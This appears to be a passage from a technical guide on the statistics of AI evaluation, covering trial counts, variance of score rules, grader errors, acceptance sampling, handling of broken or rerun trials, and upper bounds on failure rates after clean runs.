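A rule whose result varies less from one evaluation to the next needs fewer trials to detect a given difference between systems. The table shows the variance of each numeric rule's result over ten trials, as a multiple of the variance of a single trial.

| Distribution of scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.344 |
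| Spread evenly over a fixed range | 0.100 | 0.227 | 0.083 |
| 92 with probability 0.8, otherwise 12 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.599 |

If scores are normally distributed, the median of ten trials is about as precise as the mean of seven, and the minimum of ten is about as precise as the mean of three. Suppose two systems have the same spread of scores but one is better by one standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 16 trials per system with the mean, 24 with the median and 60 with the minimum. For the minimum, the evaluator would divide the 60 trials into six sets of ten and average the six minima.

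Taking a single minimum over more trials reduces variance much less efficiently than averaging them. The minimum of 100 standard normal scores has a variance of 0.184, while their mean has a variance of 0.01.

The order changes with other distributions. If scores spread evenly over a fixed range, the lowest of ten nearly always falls close to the bottom of the range, so the minimum is the most precise of the three. The last row resembles System A, which fails badly in a fifth of its trials. Here the median varies least because it ignores the failures unless at least five of the ten trials fail. Low variance alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a rule.

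### More trials or more items

Most benchmarks have many items, and items usually differ from each other more than repeated trials of the same item do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas that much of the later work builds on. For n independent items, the standard error of the mean score is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

where s is the score on an item. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. With K trials per item, the variance of the benchmark mean has the same two terms as in Milletarì and Kundu's framework:

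Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) is the variance between items in the system's true average score, and E[σ²] is the average variance between trials of the same item.

More trials reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. In one of Miller's examples, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Running two trials per item instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and running four reduces it by half, but no number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds. A thousand trials of 30 mathematics problems would measure very precisely how well a system solves those 30, but would give little information about whether it would find another 30 harder.

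To compare two systems, A and B, the evaluator needs this many items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the variance between items in the true difference between the two systems.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between trials of the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per item.

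The formula assumes that both systems take the same items and that the evaluator subtracts their scores item by item. This removes the variation in item difficulty that both systems share. If the two systems' true scores on the items have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is half what it would be with no correlation.

The next table applies the formula to a difference of 3 percentage points, using values from Miller's examples (ω² = 1/9 and a variance of 1/6 between trials for each system).

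| Trials per item | Items needed | Total trials per system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,876 | 3,876 |
| 2 | 2,423 | 4,846 |
| 5 | 1,551 | 7,755 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Unlimited | 969 | Unlimited |

With fewer than 969 items, no number of trials gives 80% power to detect a 3-point difference. Miller calculates that on a 198-item benchmark, going from one trial per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited trials would lower it only to about 6.6.

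Evaluators sometimes try to reduce the variation between trials by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against this unless the system will also run at that temperature. In a true/false test, an item the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and an item it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. The variation between trials turns into variation between items, which more trials can't reduce. In the example with evenly spread success rates, the variance between items, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

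Treating repeated trials as separate items made the standard error far too small in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, and it also makes p-values unreliable. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes tests for whether a change has damaged a model. The tests therefore average each item's trials before comparing the averages.

### How much repetition helps in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured the limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), using 16 models and 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of problems, which left little variation between trials for repetition to remove. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 42% in Miller's example, where success rates are evenly spread.

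These figures come from one benchmark, run at a low temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues expect repetition to help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. They did not test the higher temperatures that are common elsewhere.

They also calculated that pooling all 495 runs of a model as if the runs were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about these 99 problems only, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling treats differences in difficulty as random noise. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

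Repetition can still be worthwhile if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of trials per item that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

K = √((E[σ²]/Var(x)) × (cost of a new item/cost of a trial))

On their benchmark, repeating trials is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial, and five trials per problem are optimal if it costs about 88 times as much. They recommend a pilot with two or three trials per problem, which is enough to estimate both variances and decide whether more repetition is worth the money.

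*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had language models revise their own scaffolds in 27 independent attempts and compared each attempt's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 before and after two revisions. The change in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points between attempts, so the study had 80% power to detect an average change of about 6.4 points. Testing every version of each scaffold ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. If the one scaffold with measured run-to-run variation is typical, this would have lowered the detectable change only to about 5.7 points. Running 126 attempts instead would cost about $85,000 in total and could detect a change of about 3 points.

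### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The calculation is simpler if the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, because only the variation between runs then matters. Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, give this formula for the number of runs per agent:

runs = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the run scores and Δ is the difference to detect. The median σ in their data was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power then takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. For the least variable configuration, 8 runs would be enough for a 1-point improvement, and for the most variable it would take 51.

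The formula assumes that run scores are roughly normal and that the evaluator already knows σ. A normality test found no significant departure in 11 of 12 configurations, though Bjarnason and colleagues note that ten runs are too few for the test to detect much. For differences of 5 points or more, the formula often gives only one or two runs. A single run provides no estimate of σ, so the evaluator then has to take it from earlier evaluations.

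A 1-point improvement that persists over 36 runs may be specific to those 500 tasks. If ω² were 1/9, as in Miller's example, a comparison on 500 tasks would have 80% power to detect a difference on similar tasks only if that difference were at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited runs. The limit is probably lower for two versions of the same agent, since they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

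*ReasonBENCH* ran each configuration 30 times. To justify this, the researchers first calculated that a test could reliably detect a 5-point difference in means only if the standard deviation between runs was no more than 2.1 points. They then calculated that it would take 9 runs to show that a configuration with a true standard deviation of 4 points exceeds this limit. Comparing the means of two such configurations takes more runs. By Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, detecting a 5-point difference with 90% power takes about 14 runs each.

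Thirty runs is well above both numbers. The typical 95% confidence interval in *ReasonBENCH* was about 5 points wide after 3 runs, between 2 and 3 points after 10, and just under 2 points after 30, so most of the narrowing came in the first ten runs. A single run would be risky because, on one question-answering test, the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

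### Catching occasional failures

A comparison of means can have excellent power and still miss a rare disaster. Suppose a system fails badly with probability q in each trial, independently of the other trials. As with pass^k, it gets through all k trials with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| True failure rate | 5 trials | 10 trials | 30 trials | 100 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
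| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

If the true failure rate is 10%, five trials have a 59% chance of including no failures, and at a 1% failure rate that chance rises to 95.1%. This limits both the minimum and the minimum tier, because they can reflect only failures that occurred in the trials.

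*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small Gemma model that failed in about 5.5% of its outputs at temperature zero. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few samples per prompt and stabilised only after a moderate number. At a 5.5% failure rate, five samples include no failures about three quarters of the time.

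The number of trials also affects how often two evaluations agree. Suppose 5% of a system's trials are Critical and the rest are Good. A ten-trial evaluation gives a result of Good 60% of the time and Critical 40%, so two such evaluations disagree 48% of the time. They would disagree less than 10% of the time with one trial each, because both would usually miss the failure, or with 59 trials each, because both would usually catch it. Agreement between two small evaluations is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

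Comparing two systems' failure rates takes far more trials than discovering that failures happen. If a system fails in 5% of trials, 59 trials will probably include at least one failure, but showing that it fails more often than a system with a 2.5% failure rate takes about 900 trials of each.

Spreading the trials over more items helps here too. Suppose a system always fails on one item in a hundred and never on the others. An evaluator who tests 300 randomly chosen items once each has a 95% chance of finding a failure, while testing three items 100 times each gives a 3% chance. If the system instead failed at random in 1% of trials on every item, both designs would have the same 95% chance. For a fixed total number of trials, testing new randomly chosen items is always at least as likely to find a failure as repeating old ones. But repeats are necessary to find out whether a failure happens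 every time.

Repeating trials becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If a model fails once in a million trials on average, an evaluator needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. This method samples outputs from a version of the model modified to fail more often, then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. The method estimates the failure probability for one fixed prompt, so the evaluator still has to choose which prompts to test.

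### Acceptance sampling

Factories and food inspectors have the same problem when they judge a batch of goods from a sample. An acceptance sampling plan specifies how many units to inspect, n, and how many defective units to tolerate, c. If c is zero, inspectors reject the batch when they find one defective unit, so a batch with a share p of defective units passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the probability that a system passes a rule requiring n trials without a Critical result, where p is its chance of a Critical result in each trial.

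Statisticians judge a sampling plan by its operating characteristic curve, which shows the probability of accepting a batch at each true defect rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that tests 52 units and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. The table compares it with a plan that tests 17 units and allows no defects, chosen because it has nearly the same chance of rejecting a batch with 12% defects.

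| True defect rate | Accepted: 52 units, up to 3 defects | Accepted: 17 units, no defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 41.8% |
| 8% | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| 12% | 11.5% | 11.4% |

The zero-defect plan needs a third as many inspections as the larger plan, but it rejects about one in six batches with a 1% defect rate, while the larger plan accepts nearly all of them. A 1% defect rate is probably tolerable for cosmetic scratches, in which case the zero-defect plan wastes good batches. But the larger plan is far too lenient for an agent that leaks medical records in 1% of its trials. Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?* recommends zero-defect plans for organisations that must reject a batch after a single defect, and notes that these plans save inspections only when quality is very good.

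Food law uses zero-defect plans for dangerous bacteria. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), inspectors test five samples of minced meat intended to be eaten raw for salmonella, and one positive sample makes the batch unsatisfactory. For dried infant formula, they test 30 samples and also allow no positives. If a tenth of the possible samples from a batch were contaminated, five samples would all test negative 59% of the time, and 30 samples would all test negative 4% of the time. The larger sample therefore makes the infant formula plan much stricter.

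The regulation has a mixed rule for histamine, a toxin that builds up in some fish. Inspectors take nine samples. The mean must not exceed 100 mg/kg, at most two samples may be between 100 and 200, and none may exceed 200. The rule limits the typical level and the number of moderately bad samples, and good samples can't make up for a very bad one.

Zero-failure tests are also easy to pass by repeating them. A system with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance of completing ten trials without a failure. A developer who repeats the test after each rejection, without changing the system, has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. The evaluator should therefore count the trials from all attempts, unless the developer has fixed the fault.

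### A Bayesian estimate for graded outcomes

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian method for pass/fail and graded outcomes. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible probabilities of each category, and updates it with the observed trials. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary trial to each category. A category that occurs in c of N trials then has an estimated probability of (c + 1)/(N + m), where m is the number of categories.

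With four tiers, System A's eight Good trials and two Critical ones give an estimated probability of a Critical trial of 3/14, or 21%. System B's ten Acceptable trials give 1/14, or 7%, which comes entirely from the prior. With only ten trials, the prior strongly influences the estimates for rare outcomes.

The evaluator then gives each category a weight and averages over categories and items. With the same weights as before, from 3 for Good down to 0 for Critical, A scores 2.14 and B scores 1.86. If Critical counts as −10 instead, A drops to 0 and B to 1.14, so the order reverses. The method uses graded outcomes well, but it depends on the weights as much as any average of tiers does. An evaluator who doesn't want to set weights could use only the estimated probability of a Critical trial.

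The method also gives an exact formula for the standard deviation of each score. To compare two systems, the evaluator divides the difference between their scores by the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. On a large enough set of items, a result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the ranking is right. Hariri and colleagues treat the systems as tied if the result is below 1.645.

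One study tested how quickly rankings settle by running 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems. A ranking counted as settled once it matched the one from all 80 trials and stayed the same. The Bayesian ranking took an average of 44.2 trials to settle on HMMT'25 and 27.1 on BrUMO'25, compared with 69.5 and 48.5 for the best version of pass@k. On AIME'25, neither method settled within 80 trials.

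This result is about the mean. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian score always ranks systems in the same order as their mean score. Their reference ranking is also the order of the means over all 80 trials, which favours methods that estimate the mean. Even with unlimited trials, pass@k and pass^k can rank systems differently from the mean, as pass^20 appeared to do on Thinkingbox. The convergence figures are a good reason not to use pass@k as a substitute for the mean, but they don't show which measure suits someone who needs every trial to succeed.

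The Bayesian method also needs many trials to rank models with similar success rates. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials of every question, the ranking was still wrong about one time in six. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question, or almost 6,000 answers per model, and the result would apply only to those 30 questions.

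A prior based on real data can help when there are few trials. Hariri and colleagues simulated updated versions of eight models and used results from the old versions as the prior. Using up to four old trials per question improved the ranking when there were fewer than about five new ones. Using eight or sixteen made the ranking worse when there were more new trials, because the old results outweighed evidence of what had changed.

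## When the lowest score is a measurement error

With more trials, a rare failure is more likely to appear, but the grader is also more likely to mark at least one safe trial as a failure. A single mistake of this kind can set the minimum, even though such mistakes hardly affect the mean.

### How rare grading errors decide a minimum

Suppose a system never misbehaves, but its grader has an independent 1% chance of marking each safe trial as a failure. The chance that the grader marks all 100 trials in a test correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the system receives at least one false failure in 63.4% of such tests. A system that really fails 1% of the time would show a failure just as often under a perfect grader, so nobody could tell the two systems apart from the minimum alone.

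The mean of the same trials would be about 99% instead of 100%. If the grader also misses some real failures, the two kinds of error partly cancel in the mean. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue, the automated judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. These errors don't cancel in a minimum, because missing a real failure in one trial doesn't remove a false failure in another.

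Graded scores have the same problem. If every answer deserves 80 but the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of 100 trials will usually be within a point of 80. The expected minimum is 67.5, the same as if the grader made no errors and the quality of the answers varied that much.

### How likely a flagged failure is to be real

Let q be the system's true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of safe trials that it flags by mistake. Real failures that the grader flags make up sq of all trials, and false flags make up f(1 − q). The probability that a flagged failure is real is therefore

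P(real | flagged) = sq / (sq + f(1 − q))

We can take realistic error rates from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right, which gives s = 87.1% and f = 3.2%, although a safety grader could do better or worse. Suppose a system fails in 10 of 1,000 trials. The grader would flag about 8.7 of the 10 real failures and 31.6 of the 990 safe trials, so only 22% of its flags would be real. That share would be 75% if the system failed in 10% of trials, and below 3% if it failed in 0.1%. Flags are therefore least reliable when failures are rare, which is when evaluators have most reason to look at the minimum.

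The Rogan–Gladen estimator, (p − f)/(s − f), estimates the true failure rate from p, the share of trials flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges. In the worked case, 4.03% of trials are flagged and the formula recovers the true rate of 1%. It can correct the failure rate but not the minimum score, because it doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

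The formula also needs accurate error rates. Three mistakes in 94 pairs are compatible with a false-flag rate from about 1% to 9%, so all the flags in the worked case could be false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely separates good from bad. In the recommender study, three corrected rates were negative because one catalogue had only three human-labelled examples of missing items.

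### The MLCommons grader check

MLCommons used a language model called LlamaGuard to grade responses to version 0.5 of its safety benchmark. LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses (4.8%) as unsafe. To check its grades, Vidgen and colleagues sampled up to ten flagged responses for each combination of system and hazard, 660 in total, and another 660 that LlamaGuard had passed. Three trained annotators labelled each response, and the majority label was used.

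| LlamaGuard's verdict | Annotators: unsafe | Annotators: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe (660) | 358 (54%) | 302 (46%) |
| Safe (660) | 88 (13%) | 572 (87%) |

LlamaGuard's accuracy was about 85% when weighted by how often it gave each verdict. Vidgen and colleagues considered this sufficient for a proof of concept, and it may be sufficient for comparing percentages. It is much less reassuring under the benchmark's lowest-grade rule, because three flags on the weapons test were enough to keep a system from getting a Low risk grade. If flags on that test were right as often as in the sample, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of the three was false.

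Missed failures may have been a larger problem than false flags. If the sample's percentages held for all the responses, there would be about 12,000 false flags and 71,000 missed failures, and the true unsafe rate would be about 15%. These estimates are rough, because the sample did not represent systems and hazards in proportion to their number of responses.

For version 1.0, MLCommons replaced LlamaGuard with a group of models tuned to miss as few violations as possible. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the new grader therefore often flags safe responses and that grading error was the largest source of uncertainty they observed. Most grades compare a system with a reference that the same grader has scored, so much of the bias cancels. It doesn't cancel for the top grade, which has a fixed limit of 0.1%, and it wouldn't cancel for the worst single response.

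### Safety scores without ground truth

Evaluators often have no human labels to check a grader against. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) examined how far safety scores can be trusted without such labels. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one language model plays the user and probes the system over several turns. Another judges the conversation on a five-step scale from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool rescales the average to a score out of 100 and reports the share of critical failures separately.

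The study compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5 on the same conversations. A critical miss meant that GPT-5 rated a failure critical or high and the other judge rated it low or passed it. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, had a critical-miss rate of 44%. The two largest, with 35 and 122 billion, had rates of about 10%. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier verdicts this badly in 4% of cases, so part of the 10% is probably random.

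If only one trial is critical, a judge with a 10% miss rate will give the wrong minimum tier about one time in ten. Most disagreements between the better judges and GPT-5 were of a single step, which has little effect on an average but changes the minimum tier if the step is between critical and high. A judge that agrees with GPT-5 may still be wrong, since language models can make the same mistakes.

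Gautam and colleagues also tested how quickly scores settle as runs are added. For models with their safety training intact, the typical distance from the ten-run score fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they consider ten runs enough for their comparisons. However, the nine runs came from the same ten. Leaving out one run in ten always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the drop from 8.3 to 0.9 follows from arithmetic alone. The average of nine new runs would typically be about 3 points from the system's long-run average. These figures also describe the average score, and the lowest grade may settle more slowly.

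The study ends by comparing two model families, Borealis and Gemma, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 6 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). Both would have had a minimum tier of Critical. On language scenarios, the two families had similar average scores, but Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes.

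### Missed failures and faulty tests

An automated check can also miss failures entirely, which makes the minimum look too good. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true failure rate here, because zero flags contain no information about it.

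Software tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and sometimes reject correct ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five previously accepted solutions from the top 30 agents was wrong. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests depended on details of the reference solution and could reject other valid solutions.

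OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This is good evidence that the benchmark rejects valid solutions, but because the audit examined only failures, it provides little evidence of how often the benchmark accepts wrong ones. *RoboBugBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the benchmark's original review in 2024.

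*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairs, mostly to the grading code, raised the pass rates of five of those tasks from at most 15% to over 50%. Before the repairs, an agent could have solved these five tasks in every trial and still had a minimum score of 0.

### Should broken runs count?

Some trials fail because the agent runs out of time, a tool stops working, or the output is in a format the software can't read. When Anthropic enforced strict resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. At 5.8%, ten trials have a 45% chance of including at least one such error, and if it is scored as 0, it becomes the minimum.

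The case for excluding these trials is the same as for other faulty measurements. If two equally good agents take the same test and the network fails during one agent's trial, counting the failure would rank that agent lower because of bad luck.

Low scores caused by infrastructure faults can be worth counting because the same faults may occur in deployment, where users can't discard the results. The agent may also have caused the fault. Anthropic describes a statistics task on which some models ran out of memory because they first installed a large set of software packages, while others wrote the necessary code themselves.

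Excluding crashes can also inflate the score. When Anthropic tripled the resource limits, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not rise significantly. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so excluding them would mainly have removed failures.

Timeouts are harder to classify because a time limit can be part of the task. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed trials on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with one scaffold to 68% with another. Extending the limit closed a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds for GPT-5.4, so the gap mostly reflected speed. An operator who needs an answer within ten minutes should count a slow trial as a failure, while one who can wait overnight should set a longer limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and its remaining errors are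 mostly refusals and outputs that exceed the model's length limit, which should count because they are the model's own behaviour.

Whether a malformed output counts as a failure also depends on the intended use. If the customer's software would reject the output too, the trial is a real failure. If only the grading program can't read it, someone should fix the program and grade the output again.

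It generally makes sense to exclude faults that could occur only in the test and to count faults that users would also encounter. Evaluators can study faults of the second kind more systematically by causing them on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did with tool failures. Even when a fault justifies excluding a trial, someone should read the log up to the fault, because the agent may already have failed catastrophically, for example by sending medical records to a stranger before losing its connection.

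### Rerunning only the bad trials

Rerunning a trial because its low score looks like a fluke, and keeping only the new result, can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system fails in 10% of trials, which gives it a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure. If the evaluator reruns each failed trial once and keeps the second result, a failure stays on record only if the system fails both times, which has a probability of 1%. The chance of ten trials with no recorded failure rises to 90%.

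The reported minimum is then the lowest of ten selected scores, because only the bad trials were rerun. If System A from the earlier example scores 12 in a fifth of all trials, rerunning its two bad trials once each would have a 64% chance of raising its minimum from 12 to about 90.

Rerunning only the trials that broke down can also introduce a bias, though it seems safer. Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, quotes a warning from the AI company DeepSeek that restarting interrupted answers from scratch favours short ones, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. Suppose an agent takes a long route in half of its trials, and a fault interrupts half of the long ones. If the evaluator restarts every interrupted trial until it finishes, only a third of the completed trials will have taken the long route. Failures that occur mainly on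 that route will be underrepresented in the results.

Evaluation tools make such retries easy. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option in Inspect that reruns samples after an error and keeps the original errors in the log. It also warns that retries can shift the distribution of results. A guide from LangChain shows how to leave failed runs out of the log, rerun only those examples and add the new results to the same experiment. A reader of that experiment would not know how many runs had failed at first.

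### A checking procedure

Evaluators can guard against most of these errors with a fixed procedure:

1. Before the first trial, write down which faults invalidate a trial and what evidence is required, such as a server log. Also set the share of invalid trials that would void the whole evaluation. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains how to set such a threshold in Inspect.
2. Apply these rules to every trial, whatever its score. The person who decides should preferably not see the scores. Keep a record of every invalid trial, including any that a new trial replaces.
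3. Have people review the lowest trials. If they overturn the lowest score, the next lowest becomes the minimum, so they should continue until a score stands.
4. Have them review a random sample of apparently good trials too.
5. After repairing a fault in the test, apply the repair to all trials. Terminal-Bench's rule is to regrade after a change to the grader and to rerun after a change to the agent's environment.
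6. Report both the raw and the corrected results.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but if people review only low-scoring trials, their corrections will nearly always raise the minimum. Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit method to 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, and a human team reviewed all of them. The method flagged 14 tasks, and the team confirmed that 12 were defective. The team also found defects that the method had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

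A small sample can miss bad trials if they are rare. If 13% of the passed trials are bad, as in the MLCommons check, reviewing 20 of them gives a 94% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are bad, the chance is 18%. Reviewers should see the good and bad trials mixed together, without the grader's verdicts. In the recommender study, the form showed human labellers the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced the labels.

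Human reviewers make mistakes too. The three MLCommons annotators were unanimous on only 85% of the responses, even though the prompts were fairly clear-cut. So it is worth having several people review any trial that would decide the result, and reporting any disagreement they can't settle.

A final report might give a raw minimum tier of Critical, which 4 of 200 trials received, and a corrected minimum tier of Weak, based on the 198 valid trials. It would explain that reviewers overturned all four Critical grades, that a server outage invalidated two trials, and that a review of 50 apparently good trials found no missed failures.

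## What a run without failures proves

An evaluator who sees no catastrophic failure in a set of trials can report "no failure observed", which describes the test, or conclude that the system's failure rate is below a stated bound. That bound depends on the number of trials, the confidence level and several assumptions. At 95% confidence, it falls from about 26% after 10 clean trials to 0.03% after 10,000, while "no failure observed" is equally true in both cases.

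### The largest failure rate a clean run allows

A clean run of n trials has probability (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the failure rate per trial. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability is only 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is conservative because it always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula.

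| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.10017% |

An evaluator needs at least 59, 299 or 2,995 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 5%, 1% or 0.1% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the approximate upper bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, which for 299 trials is an increase from 1.0% to 1.6%. If that failure is catastrophic, learning that the system can fail this way matters more than the change in the bound.

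The 95% confidence level limits how often the method misleads us. If a system's true failure rate is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 trials is at most one in twenty. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. To get such a probability, the evaluator needs a prior, as in the Bayesian method for graded outcomes. A uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), but an evaluator who knows that the previous version failed often should use a prior that gives more weight to high failure rates.

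### A hospital protocol with a minimum number of clean cases

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind for hospitals in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. A small language model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The hospital wants to accept the best-supported diagnoses automatically and send the rest to doctors. It first runs the system on local cases with known diagnoses and takes the half with the highest scores for supporting evidence. It allows automatic acceptance only if the 95% lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses in that half is at least 95%.

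The protocol uses the Wilson bound, an approximation. When all m accepted cases are correct, the lower bound is m/(m + z²), where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, so the hospital needs at least 52 accepted cases without an error. The exact formula requires 59. A system with an error rate of exactly 5% would get through 52 cases without an error 6.9% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

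If the system fails, the protocol runs every consultation five times, combines the diagnoses and tests again. Correcting for this second chance raises the minimum to 73 cases. Qiu and colleagues also tried a lenient version with a nominal confidence of 84%, which requires only 19 cases with no failures. A system with a 5% error rate would pass that version 38% of the time.

Larger groups can pass with a few errors. Three errors in 150 cases are acceptable, although one in 60 is too many. That is reasonable for mistakes the hospital can tolerate in up to 5% of accepted cases. A misdiagnosis it regards as catastrophic would need a separate, much lower limit.

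The system's accepted diagnoses were correct 98.9% of the time on 551 cases of common acute conditions, but only 55% of the time on 274 cases from nine groups of specialties. Two larger models did better but still failed the test, even with the target lowered to 90%, so the protocol sent every case to a doctor.

Higher targets quickly become hard to certify. When Qiu and colleagues raised the target to 98%, the protocol sent every case to doctors in more than 85% of simulations on two sets of acute cases. Each simulation used 300 calibration cases and accepted about half of them. With about 150 accepted cases, a single error is enough to prevent certification at 98%.

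### From one use to a million

A failure rate that seems low for one use can make at least one failure almost certain over many uses. The formula for the chance of catching a failure in a test also gives the chance of at least one failure in use.

| Failure rate per use | Clean trials needed to support it | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
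| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the true rate equals the bound. A system with 2,995 clean trials may never fail, but the trials can't rule out almost 1,000 failures in a million uses.

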